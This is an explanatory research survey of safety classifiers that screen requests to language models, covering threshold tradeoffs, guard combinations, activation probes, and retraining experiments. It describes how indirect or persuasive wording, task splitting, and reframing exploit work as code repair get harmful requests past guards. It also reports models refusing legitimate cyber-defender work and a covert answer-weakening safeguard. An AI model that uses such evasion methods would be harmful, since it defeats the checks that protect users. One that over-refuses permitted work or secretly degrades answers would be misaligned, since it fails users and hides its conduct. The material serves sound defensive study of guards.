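The first increases in the threshold add far fewer false alarms per extra catch than the later ones. For Qwen3Guard, going from 1% to 2% adds about 40 false alarms for each extra harmful request caught, while going from 5% to 10% adds about 950. A 2% threshold may suit an operator who uses a flag only to trigger a second check, but few operators could justify going from 5% to 10%. The extra false alarms also fall on prompts that guards already find difficult. Qwen3Guard flagged 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts that contain alarming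 words at the 1% threshold and 11.2% at the 10% threshold.

### Other harmless traffic

A threshold's false-positive rate depends on the traffic used to measure it. Karne repeated the test with 10,000 harmless messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of conversations with chatbots. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the WildChat messages flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of these, so keeping the rate at 1% required thresholds that flagged fewer messages. With those thresholds, WildGuard's misses rose from 177 to 258, Qwen3Guard's from 245 to 330, and gpt-oss-safeguard's from 162 to 270.

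For these three guards, changing the harmless sample hurt performance about as much as doubling the false-positive rate had helped it, or more. The 100 highest-scoring messages determine the threshold, so a few harmful messages mislabeled as harmless in the sample could raise it noticeably.

### Combining guards

An operator might run two guards and flag a request if either one flags it. At their separate 1% thresholds, WildGuard missed 177 of the 344 requests and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153, while the two together missed 108. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only about 79 requests (177 × 153 / 344), so they tend to miss the same ones.

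The pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless messages. When Karne allowed gpt-oss-safeguard alone to flag the same share, it missed 116, so most of the pair's improvement came from accepting more false alarms. Keeping the pair's total at 1% required stricter thresholds for both guards, and together they then missed 163. At that 1% limit, none of the 21 possible pairs of guards and probes beat the best single guard.

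For this pair, converting each guard's score to a rank among harmless messages and then averaging the ranks worked better, reducing the misses to 133. Averaging did not beat the best single guard for any other pair. Flagging a request whenever any of seven detectors did, with a shared false-alarm limit of 1%, gave 184 misses. A weak guard uses up part of that limit but catches few harmful requests.

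### Reading the protected model

The other three of the seven detectors use Gemma's activations instead of the text. Karne trained two of them, a linear probe and an attention probe, on 3,000 prompts from WildGuard's training data. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The third detector, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the average activations for 100 harmful prompts and for 100 harmless ones.

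At a false-positive rate of 1%, these detectors flagged 43% to 45% of the indirect requests and 87% to 99% of the blunt ones. Among the indirect requests, they caught 66% to 71% of those Gemma refused but only 21% to 24% of those it answered. Each detector missed 259 to 270 of the 344 requests, more than any text guard except Llama Guard 3. AUROC was again misleading, because for indirect requests it was higher for the attention probe (0.92) than for Qwen3Guard (0.85), even though Qwen3Guard missed fewer of the 344.

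Gemma seems to answer some indirect requests because it represents them as fairly harmless, and a detector built on that representation probably misses them for the same reason. Karne took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts as a "harm" direction, and measured how far each request lay along it, in standard deviations of the harmless messages. Indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1, and those it answered averaged 1.2. The threshold that flags 1% of harmless messages is 2.1, between the two averages.

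Lowering the threshold also helps only partly with indirect requests. With the threshold set to give a 10% false-positive rate, half of the indirect requests that were answered still scored below it, compared with 14% of those that were refused.

### Making a request look blunter inside the guard

The same measurement inside Qwen3Guard also rose with blunter wording. To test whether bluntness itself affects the verdict, Karne changed the guard's activations directly. The first step was to average, over half of the requests, the difference between the activations for the blunt version and those for the indirect one. Call this difference d. For the other half, Karne took the indirect requests that Gemma had answered and replaced the activations h with

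h′ = h + α · d

where α sets the size of the push. At α = 1, the activations move by one average step from indirect to blunt, while the text stays exactly the same. The shares that Qwen3Guard flagged were:

| α | Push towards blunt | Same, minus the harm direction | Push learned from harmless requests | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
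| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The push in the fourth column comes from 450 harmless WildChat requests in indirect and blunt wording, so it contains nothing about harm, yet it had nearly the same effect. Qwen3Guard seems to treat a blunt style as a sign of danger. This resembles a keyword shortcut, except that the cue is a style instead of a word.

A weakness of the experiment is that bluntness and harm overlap inside the guard. At full strength, the push learned from harmless requests also raised the guard's harm measurement by 3.8 standard deviations. Removing one harm direction also does not remove everything the guard represents about harm. Karne tested only one guard and treats the result as consistent with the other findings, not as proof of them.

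### How far the results reach

The main pattern also appeared with another protected model, Qwen3-32B. It answered 482 indirect requests and 27 blunt ones, including 470 requests that it answered only when they were worded indirectly. The four text guards missed between 195 and 422 of these 470. However, gpt-oss-safeguard had about the same recall on indirect requests whether Qwen refused or answered them. The probes were tested only with Gemma.

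All the requests were single messages in English. A language model wrote the indirect versions, so the study doesn't measure how common such wording is among real attackers. The guards judged only the requests. Checking Gemma's answers as well might have caught some of the harmful ones, even when the request looked innocent.

People can often recognise a harmful aim that a request only implies, even when guards miss it. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) had people and guards judge the same texts. They added harmful reasons to ordinary kitchen tasks in a robot simulator, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick, and worded each reason indirectly, directly and bluntly. People saw the harm in 82% of the indirect instructions and wrongly saw harm in 10% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 6% of the indirect instructions, and WildGuard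 and Qwen3Guard flagged none. All three flagged more than 90% of the blunt ones.

Even when instructions stated the harmful purpose as a plain fact, WildGuard flagged none of them and Llama Guard 3 flagged only a third. The thresholds came from chat messages and may not suit robot instructions, so Karne and Balaji recalibrated them on harmless robot instructions. At false-positive rates of 1% to 3%, the robot still carried out 50% to 90% of the indirect requests without a flag. For most of the guards, getting that share below half meant flagging about 10% of harmless instructions. The test is small, with 51 reasons for five tasks in one simulated kitchen. Still, people recognised most of the implied aims, so ambiguity can't be the main reason the guards missed them.

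### Public prompts and new ones

Wider tests use more varied disguises but control less. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten public guards on 1,445 prompts. Most came from published collections, and 145 were new prompts written for the study, mainly in professional settings such as business or research. Accuracy on the two groups differed widely for some guards:

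| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Part of the drop in the table comes from the mix of prompts, though Young reads it as showing that every guard gets much worse on new attacks. More than a third of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that passes almost everything scores much lower on the new set. The separate figures for harmless and harmful prompts imply that Qwen3Guard did get much worse, with recall falling from about 91% to about 30%. Llama Guard 3's recall fell only from about 22% to 19%, because it missed most harmful prompts in both groups.

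The size of the drop also depended on the kind of framing. On average, the guards missed 87% of the harmful prompts in a business setting, 82% of those that relied on social engineering and 74% of those in a research setting. They missed about 45% of the jailbreaks collected from the internet and between 8% and 24% of the prompts in each JailbreakBench category. The new categories are small, with 28 business prompts and 10 social engineering prompts.

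The new prompts differ from the public ones in content as well as wording, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Some of the misses may be correct verdicts. One of the printed examples only asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and passing it is reasonable when the guard has no other context. Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the data can't prove it.

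In 11% to 14% of cases, two of the ten guard models answered the prompt instead of classifying it, which no threshold could fix.

An error analysis in *GLiGuard* found similar weak points in a much smaller guard model. The model missed harmful prompts that used fiction or role-play, only implied their aim, or lacked context, although some apparent misses came from doubtful labels. This kind of analysis identifies types of failure but doesn't measure how common they are.

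The guard also has a separate detector for 11 kinds of jailbreak strategy. Letting that detector mark a prompt as unsafe raised F1 on HarmBench from 95.8% to 98.5% but lowered it on OpenAI's moderation data from 73.0% to 70.3%. The average gain across five benchmarks was only 0.2 points, and the developers left the detector out of their default verdict.

A guard's results on overt test prompts are also a poor guide to its results on disguised ones. *GLiGuard* reports an F1 of 100% for Qwen3Guard on HarmBench, but at Karne's 1% threshold the guard flagged only about half of the indirectly worded HarmBench requests. Although the two tests used different thresholds, Qwen3Guard still flagged 99% of all the blunt requests at Karne's stricter one.

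### Jailbreaks that filters catch

Results for jailbreaks are more encouraging. Researchers usually count a jailbreak as a success if the answering model produces something harmful, without checking whether a filter would have stopped it. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, added the filters. They applied several kinds of attack to 417 harmful prompts and ran six filters on the results. One filter can check only prompts. The other five checked the responses too, and for them an attempt counted as undetected only if the filter flagged neither. With Mistral 7B as the answering model, some of the results were:

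| Kind of attack | Success without a filter | Undetected by OpenAI's service | Undetected by Llama Guard | Undetected by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic optimisation | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated revision by a language model | 98% | 28% | 8% | 1% |
| Nested scenarios | 85% | 25% | 7% | 2% |
| Splitting the request into parts | 67% | 29% | 26% | 2% |

Some of the undetected attempts failed to get a harmful answer, so the share of attempts that went undetected is an upper limit on the share that gave the user a harmful answer. Nested scenarios succeeded 85% of the time without a filter, but at most 25% of the time with OpenAI's moderation service and at most 7% with Llama Guard. Earlier tests of the answering model alone overstated how well such attacks would work against a product with a filter.

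Xin and colleagues state more broadly that at least one filter detects nearly every attack. This result is weaker than it sounds because PromptGuard, one of the six filters, also flagged all 417 harmless prompts paired with the harmful ones. Even without PromptGuard, which the table leaves out, most attacks fail. On prompts without any jailbreak, Llama Guard caught 96% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, caught 99% and wrongly flagged 14%, at a cost of about a cent per check.

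Part of the success comes from checking the responses. In the attack with nested scenarios, OpenAI's service flagged 34% of the prompts but 59% of the responses. Checking responses helped less in an attack that spread the request over several turns with GPT-4o. Llama Guard flagged 95% of the inputs but only 11% of the responses, partly because fewer than half of these attacks produced a harmful answer.

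The false-positive rates differ too. Llama Guard's 6% was measured on harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones, while Karne allowed each guard to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat messages. The disguises also work differently. Many jailbreaks target the answering model's training and leave the harmful request in plain view, surrounded by other text. In the invented model, such a request would keep a score near 4, while softer wording would lower it to about 1.5.

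Results from a single guard support this explanation. Karne ran Qwen3Guard, still at its 1% threshold, on several outside collections. It caught 68% of the harmful prompts in three collections made up largely of jailbreaks, but only 8% of the harmful prompts that used persuasion, such as an appeal to evidence or to an expert's authority.

Most of the attacks in the study by Xin and colleagues were also designed without regard to the filter. When the researchers let one attack program check its attempts against OpenAI's service, the program's success rate with the filter in place rose from 28% to 88%, compared with 98% without a filter.

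## When harmful and legitimate requests use the same words

A careful reader can recognize many disguised harmful requests, as people did with most of the indirect instructions for the kitchen robot. Other requests contain no clue to the sender's intent. For example, a forger and a clinic receptionist could both ask what a doctor's note normally says, with no other context.

Knowledge is called "dual-use" when it can be used for both harm and good. For example, Anthropic's explanation of its biology safeguards points out that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone asking about that step could be researching drugs or planning to poison someone.

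### A limit on any decision from the text alone

The argument has three premises:

1. Some people who mean harm send exactly the same text as people who don't.
2. The classifier receives only that text.
3. Given the same text, the classifier always returns the same verdict.

When people send the same words for different reasons, the guard must flag all of them or let all of them through. If a share q of them mean harm, the guard is wrong about q of them when it lets everyone through and about 1 − q when it flags everyone, so its error rate is at least min(q, 1 − q), the smaller of the two. For example, if q is 3%, letting 100 senders through helps 3 people who mean harm. Blocking all 100 stops those 3 but also turns away 97 others.

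The bound survives without the third premise. Some guards change their verdict from one run to the next, as gpt-oss-safeguard did in Karne's tests. If a guard flags the text with probability f, its share of errors is

f · (1 − q) + (1 − f) · q = q + f · (1 − 2q).

This is linear in f, so it is lowest when the guard either always flags the text or never does. When q is 3%, flagging half the senders at random gives errors on 50 out of 100 senders.

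Across all traffic, the lowest possible error rate is the sum of P(x) · min(q(x), 1 − q(x)) over every text x, where P(x) is the share of requests with that text and q(x) is the share of its senders who mean harm. Statisticians call this the Bayes error. A text that only harmful or only harmless people send adds nothing to it. Retraining can bring a classifier closer to this limit but never below it. For the text with q = 3%, the best possible score is 0.03. That score is perfectly calibrated, but it can't be used to tell which three of every 100 senders mean harm.

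Benchmarks tend to miss this kind of error because annotators usually see only the text and give it the same label for every sender. If they label it harmless, a guard that allows it is scored as correct, and the three harmful senders don't lower its measured recall.

### How far the premises hold

Long requests rarely match word for word, but the argument still holds when their differences reveal nothing about purpose. For example, one person may write "doctor's note" and another "sick note", but neither choice makes forgery more likely. When the differences do reveal something about purpose, a classifier can learn to use them, which makes the limit less strict.

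The share q can also change in response to the guard. Suppose 100 people send a text that the guard lets through, and 3 of them mean harm, so q is 3%. If the guard blocks other wordings and 20 more harmful senders switch to this one, 23 of 120 senders mean harm and q rises to about 19%. An operator who relies on a measurement of q from before the guard went live would underestimate it.

An operator can help a classifier distinguish between harmful and legitimate senders of the same text by giving it earlier messages, the account's history or a verified identity. A claim typed into the request, such as "I work at a clinic", is weaker evidence because anyone can type it.

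The bound also counts every error equally. By the cost rule for setting thresholds, blocking is cheaper when a miss is more than (1 − q)/q times as bad as a false alarm:

| Share who mean harm (q) | Harmful senders helped if all 1,000 pass | Harmless senders turned away if all 1,000 are blocked | Blocking is cheaper if a miss is worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 3% | 30 | 970 | 32 |
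| 20% | 200 | 800 | 4 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 1 |

Blocking 97 innocent people to stop 3 would therefore be absurd for questions about sick notes, but could be sensible for questions that help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic used this reasoning when it launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic.

If a weaker model answers flagged requests, false alarms do less harm, but people sending harmful requests get that model's help too. Blocking prevents little harm if those people could easily get the same answer elsewhere.

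### Defenders who sound like attackers

Cybersecurity has many dual-use requests because defenders study the tools and weaknesses that attackers use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026), a study from the AI data and testing company Scale AI, measured how often language models refuse to help defenders. It used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every requester had a legitimate purpose, so q was zero and every refusal was a mistake.

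The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These rates come from 2024 models that were answering the requests, so they don't measure how often a separate classifier would have flagged the same requests.

Campbell and colleagues then compared requests with and without any of 11 words common in attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload", and with and without a statement that the work was authorised:

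| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| No authorisation stated | 11.6% |
| Authorisation stated | 21.8% |
| Attack vocabulary, no authorisation stated | 28.7% |
| Attack vocabulary and authorisation stated | 50.0% |

Requests containing attack vocabulary were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, and stating that the work was authorised didn't reduce refusals. The paper overstates the comparison by calling requests with and without this vocabulary semantically equivalent. They were different requests, and those with attack vocabulary may have been for riskier things.

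Attack vocabulary also accounts for few of the refusals. The percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained any of the 11 words, and that the models refused about 37 of those. The other 250 or so refusals were of requests that contained none of the words. When Campbell and colleagues predicted refusals from attack vocabulary and stated authorisation alone, the AUROC was 0.572, barely better than guessing. It was 0.827 when they used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the whole text. They conclude that the models react more to a request's general resemblance to harmful content than to single words.

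The result for authorisation is less certain. The 50% refusal rate seems to come from about ten requests. Campbell and colleagues also removed the statements of authorisation from refused requests, and the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. If they retried only the refused requests, the rate could only fall or stay the same, so chance may explain part of the fall.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks. That would be sensible if harmful senders made such claims more often than legitimate ones do. The competition had no harmful senders, so it can't show whether they do.

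How the study counted refusals adds more uncertainty. A program searched the answers for typical refusal wording, including "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. This may have inflated the refusal rates for malware analysis (34.3%) and for hardening systems against attack (43.8%). Requests for log analysis had no refusals.

Three of the researchers labelled 200 answers themselves and found refusals in 35% of them, whereas the program had marked 50% as refusals. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their rates upper bounds. But their figures also imply that the program missed 5 refusals among the 100 answers it had passed. If 5% of the 2,099 answers it passed in the full data were also refusals, those misses would roughly equal its false detections in number.

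In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale, Campbell (2026) argues that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, who face no equivalent constraints. This is true of attackers who can do the job with a model that has no safeguards, but less so when the most capable models are available only with safeguards, as Anthropic tried to ensure with Fable 5.

### Claude Fable 5

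On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It gave Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. In its launch announcement, Anthropic justified the classifiers by saying the same queries could be beneficial from professionals and dangerous from malicious actors.

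Fable passed flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that includes both correct and mistaken flags.

Users soon found false alarms. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch from Fable to Opus, although Fable later answered it normally. Anthropic had already conceded to Fortune (2026) that its safeguards might block some benign requests at first.

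Another safeguard drew stronger criticism because it was hidden. Anthropic planned to weaken Fable's answers to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models, without telling them, so anyone flagged by mistake would not have known to report it. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible. It warned Fortune that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers.

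Researchers at Amazon got past the model's cybersecurity safeguards by presenting a security task as ordinary code repair. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Repairing a security flaw usually involves finding it first, so a developer trying to secure a program and an intruder trying to break into it could submit the same code with the same request.

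On 12 June, after the government learned of Amazon's report, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which notifies a particular company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the order covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

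### The dispute over severity

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known. The company later tested other models and reported that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In terms of the cost rule, Anthropic was arguing that a miss of this kind does little harm, because Fable gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It also warned that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

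The government's stated concern was broader. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

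Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She wrote on her blog that the behaviour Luta Security examined "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would weaken the model for defence. According to Fortune, she thinks Fable's value to defenders outweighs the risk of attackers using the technique. More than 100 security leaders also asked the government to lift the controls, according to SC Media. They argued in their letter that the bypass had only enabled secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability.

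Techzine, a trade publication, agreed that the bypass was minor and called the US response outsized, but admitted that it knew few of the details. The critics make a strong case that this bypass gave attackers little, but other requests might get past the same classifiers and do much more harm.

### Return with a wider filter

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick is quoted citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster reports of serious jailbreaks.

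Anthropic had trained a new classifier in the meantime, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company does not say how many more, and the 99% figure does not cover other ways of presenting the same task. Most people who ask for code repairs are probably ordinary developers, so most of the people affected by the broader filtering probably are too.

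Anthropic calls the harmless requests that it knowingly blocks a "safety margin". The margin was already larger for Fable than for any of its earlier models. It leaves room for error, so that someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only requests that were probably harmless. On this view, the Amazon researchers had entered the margin without reaching the dangerous abilities behind it. The margin works best when requests become more harmful the further they are from the boundary, and it gives less protection when a harmful request uses exactly the same words as a clearly safe one.

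Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft bases severity on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Such a scale would give companies and governments the same basis for estimating how much harm a missed jailbreak could do, although the estimates would still involve judgement.

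By September, Anthropic had moved the boundary again. *Made with Fable 5.1* says the new model can look for software vulnerabilities, but requests to exploit them still go to an Opus model. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this drop comes from permitting a whole category of task, so it doesn't show that the classifier has become 60% better at recognising harmless purposes. People who search for vulnerabilities to attack systems now get the same help as people who want to fix them. Anthropic offers vetted users separate access for work that remains blocked, such as testing a system by trying to break into it.

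### What theorists have proved about filters

When a harmful request and a legitimate one are worded identically, the text doesn't reveal the sender's purpose. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies a different case, in which the prompt contains a harmful instruction that a filter doesn't have time to uncover. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method for hiding a message until someone has done a long calculation. A puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes many steps, and using more computers in parallel doesn't help much.

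The main theorem shows that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there are a language model and a second source of prompts that can make it produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The second source hides an instruction inside a puzzle, and the model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't.

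The theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which nobody has proved, and that the filter can't read the protected model's internal workings. Many guards that read only text fit these conditions, but activation probes don't.

The condition on the model is harder to meet in practice. Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them. They acknowledge that this behaviour is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in computer security have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, citing a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that took more than $60 million. That is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't show that any current model behaves this way.

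Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for filters that check the model's output, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. For this proof, they construct both the model and the standard of harm so that whether an output is harmful depends on a puzzle the filter can't solve. They note that filtering outputs is easy when harm is easy to recognise. An output check could therefore catch a plainly harmful answer even if a prompt filter missed the instruction that led to it.

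The conclusion that external filters can't achieve safety is stronger than the theorems support. The theorem about prompts rules out a method that would produce a fast, reliable filter for every possible model. It doesn't give an error rate for a particular guard and model, and a guard could still stop most attacks people actually try.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had earlier found related limits using other arguments in *LLM Censorship*. One argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. It shows that if some programs behave in a certain way, such as harmfully, and others don't, no method can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves that way. A filter therefore can't be right about all the code that users submit or models write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have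 limited memory, but point out that detecting malware is still difficult in practice. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that is right about most programs.

A second argument applies if a model can write its answer in any reversible code the user specifies. Any innocent-looking answer might then be a harmful one in code. If a filter checks only the answer and must treat coded harmful text as harmful, it has to permit everything or nothing.

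This result is so strong because it requires certainty. A soup recipe could be coded instructions for a weapon, but if almost none are, q is close to zero and letting soup recipes through is almost never a mistake. The proof also doesn't cover filters that read the prompt along with the answer, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, because the prompt may contain the instruction to use a code.

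Glukhov and colleagues' third argument comes closest to the problem of identical texts. A user can divide a harmful task into harmless parts, request each part in a separate conversation, and combine the answers. A filter that checks one conversation at a time may receive only requests that legitimate users also make. This method helps experts more than beginners, because the user needs to know how the parts fit together. Glukhov and colleagues recommend that providers treat filtering as a computer security problem, where controlling access and monitoring users can reduce risks that no filter can eliminate.

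## Training classifiers to look past wording

Many indirect requests contain a clue to their purpose, but classifiers miss these requests partly because they rely on the style of wording instead. A developer can reduce this reliance by changing the training data so that each style is equally common in harmful and harmless texts. Style then no longer predicts the label, so the classifier has to use other features to reduce its loss. No amount of training can help a classifier distinguish a forger from a receptionist if both send exactly the same text.

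For a style s, such as indirect wording, the odds that a training text in that style is harmful are

odds(harmful | s) = odds(harmful) · P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless)

where P(s | harmful) is the share of harmful training texts written in that style. Suppose a training set is half harmful and half harmless, and that a third of the harmful texts are indirect but only 2% of the harmless ones. An indirect text then has a 94% chance of being harmful, so the classifier gains a lot by detecting indirectness. If a third of the harmless texts are indirect too, the chance falls to 50% and indirectness is useless.

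For the doctor's note, a developer could pair a request from the employee who never saw a doctor with one from an employee who did, both asking in the same roundabout way what the note would normally say. The two texts would differ only in whether the employee saw a doctor.

### The same requests in three wordings

Karne tried this on Qwen3Guard, using the 647 requests from the experiment on wording. Karne trained the guard on 450 of them and tested it on the other 197, so no version of a test request appeared in the training data. The results below are averages over three runs for each kind of training data. After every run, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard again flagged 1% of the 10,000 WildChat messages. The recall figures cover the 105 test requests that Gemma had answered when they were worded indirectly.

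| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Indirect harmless messages flagged | XSTest harmless prompts flagged | Persuasive harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guard as released) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 12% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 58% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 36% |

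Training on the original requests helped only moderately, probably because hardly any of them were indirect. When trained on indirect, direct and blunt versions of the same requests, the guard caught almost all harmful requests. But it also flagged 16% of harmless messages when they were worded indirectly, compared with 0.7% of the same messages in their original wording. All the deliberately indirect texts in training had been harmful, so the guard had learned to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm. An operator who checked for false alarms only on ordinary messages would not have noticed this problem.

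For the last row, Karne replaced the ordinary harmless messages with 450 WildChat messages rewritten in the same three wordings. False alarms on indirect harmless messages fell to about 1%, and recall fell only to 89%. The 89% is also the more trustworthy recall figure. A language model wrote most of the indirect requests in both training and testing, so a guard could score well just by recognising that model's style. When the harmless messages are rewritten in the same way, that style no longer reveals the label.

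The last column covers five kinds of persuasive framing, none of which appeared in training. Adding the harmless rewrites to the training data lowered recall on these framings from 58% to 36%. Some of the 58% must therefore have come from a general tendency to flag indirect wording, which the harmless rewrites removed.

Karne also measured the retrained guards' internal representations along the "harm" direction used earlier. In the released guard, indirect requests that Gemma refused scored 0.72 standard deviations higher on this direction than those Gemma answered. Training on both labels in three wordings reduced this gap to 0.12, while training on the original requests widened it to 1.20. Most of the measured requests were also in the training data, so the change may be smaller on new requests.

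### Harmless lookalikes that backfired

Retraining raised the false alarm rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, from 0.4% to at least 9%. The guard trained on the original wording had the most false alarms, so rewriting the training texts didn't cause the increase. Alarming words were common in the harmful training texts but rare in the harmless ones, which were everyday chat messages. Rewriting those messages in three wordings balanced style across the harmful and harmless texts but left this difference in vocabulary.

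Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data can reduce false alarms, but it can also make a classifier miss more harmful requests. Karne added 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench, the benchmark for unnecessary refusals. For the guard trained on both labels in three wordings, the false alarm rate on XSTest fell only from 9.4% to 8.3%. Recall on the test requests held up at 91%, but recall on persuasive prompts fell from 36% to 4%. Average recall on 24 sets of harmful prompts from outside the study fell from 55% to 44%, the released guard's starting level. A developer who tested only on requests like those in the training data would have seen a small improvement.

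The same addition ruined the guard trained on original wording. It caught 4% of the answered indirect requests and none of the persuasive prompts.

Karne's explanation is that OR-Bench prompts, like persuasive attacks, are indirect and touch on harmful topics, but are all labeled "safe". The formula for the odds supports this. Only about 2% of the original requests were indirect. If OR-Bench makes up half of the harmless texts and all of it is indirect, an indirect training text has about a 4% chance of being harmful. The guard trained on original wording could therefore learn to treat indirectness as a sign of safety. The other guard had also trained on indirect harmful requests, which protected it from this error on similar requests but not on persuasive framings absent from its training data.

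### Alarming words under both labels

A more careful repair treated alarming words in the same way as indirect wording. Karne took 450 safe requests that contain a harm word, wrote each in the three wordings, and added them to the harmless side. A second change, called a distillation term, penalised the guard for moving a harmless text's score away from the score the released guard had given it. For a harmless training text, the loss becomes

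L = −ln p(safe) + w · Σ s_k · ln(s_k / t_k)

where s_k is the new guard's probability for verdict k, t_k is the released guard's, and w sets the strength of the penalty. Qwen3Guard has three verdicts (safe, unsafe and controversial), but two are enough to see how the penalty works. If the released guard gave a text a 2% chance of being harmful and the new guard gives it 30%, the sum is about 0.58. If the new guard gives it 3%, the sum is about 0.002. Harmful texts have no such penalty, so their scores can rise freely.

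With both changes, XSTest false alarms fell from 9.4% to 4.8%, and recall on the answered indirect requests stayed at 88%. The harm-word requests alone lowered the false alarm rate to 6.8%, and using 1,500 of them instead of 450 barely lowered it further. XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, so the improvement is about a dozen fewer false alarms, and how much each change contributed is uncertain.

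The ordinary harmless messages were still necessary. When Karne trained the guard on the harm-word requests without these messages, it gave 7% to 11% of WildChat messages a score near 1. Keeping false alarms at 1% required a threshold of 0.9995, and recall fell to 40%. In an earlier trial, the harmless prompts came from OpenAssistant, another public collection of conversations. Every threshold also rose above 0.99, and the guard trained on original wording did worse than the released one. The harmless half of the training data apparently has to resemble the traffic on which the operator sets the threshold.

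False positives on alarming words became less common, but recall on persuasive prompts fell from 36% to 23%. Recall on three collections made up largely of jailbreaks rose from 69% to 74%. An operator whose users often write about killing processes or burning calories might accept this tradeoff, but one who expects patient, articulate attackers probably should not.

The results were similar for Llama Guard 3, which Karne retrained on the same data:

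| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Indirect harmless messages flagged | XSTest harmless prompts flagged | Average recall, 24 outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guard as released) | 5% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 30% |
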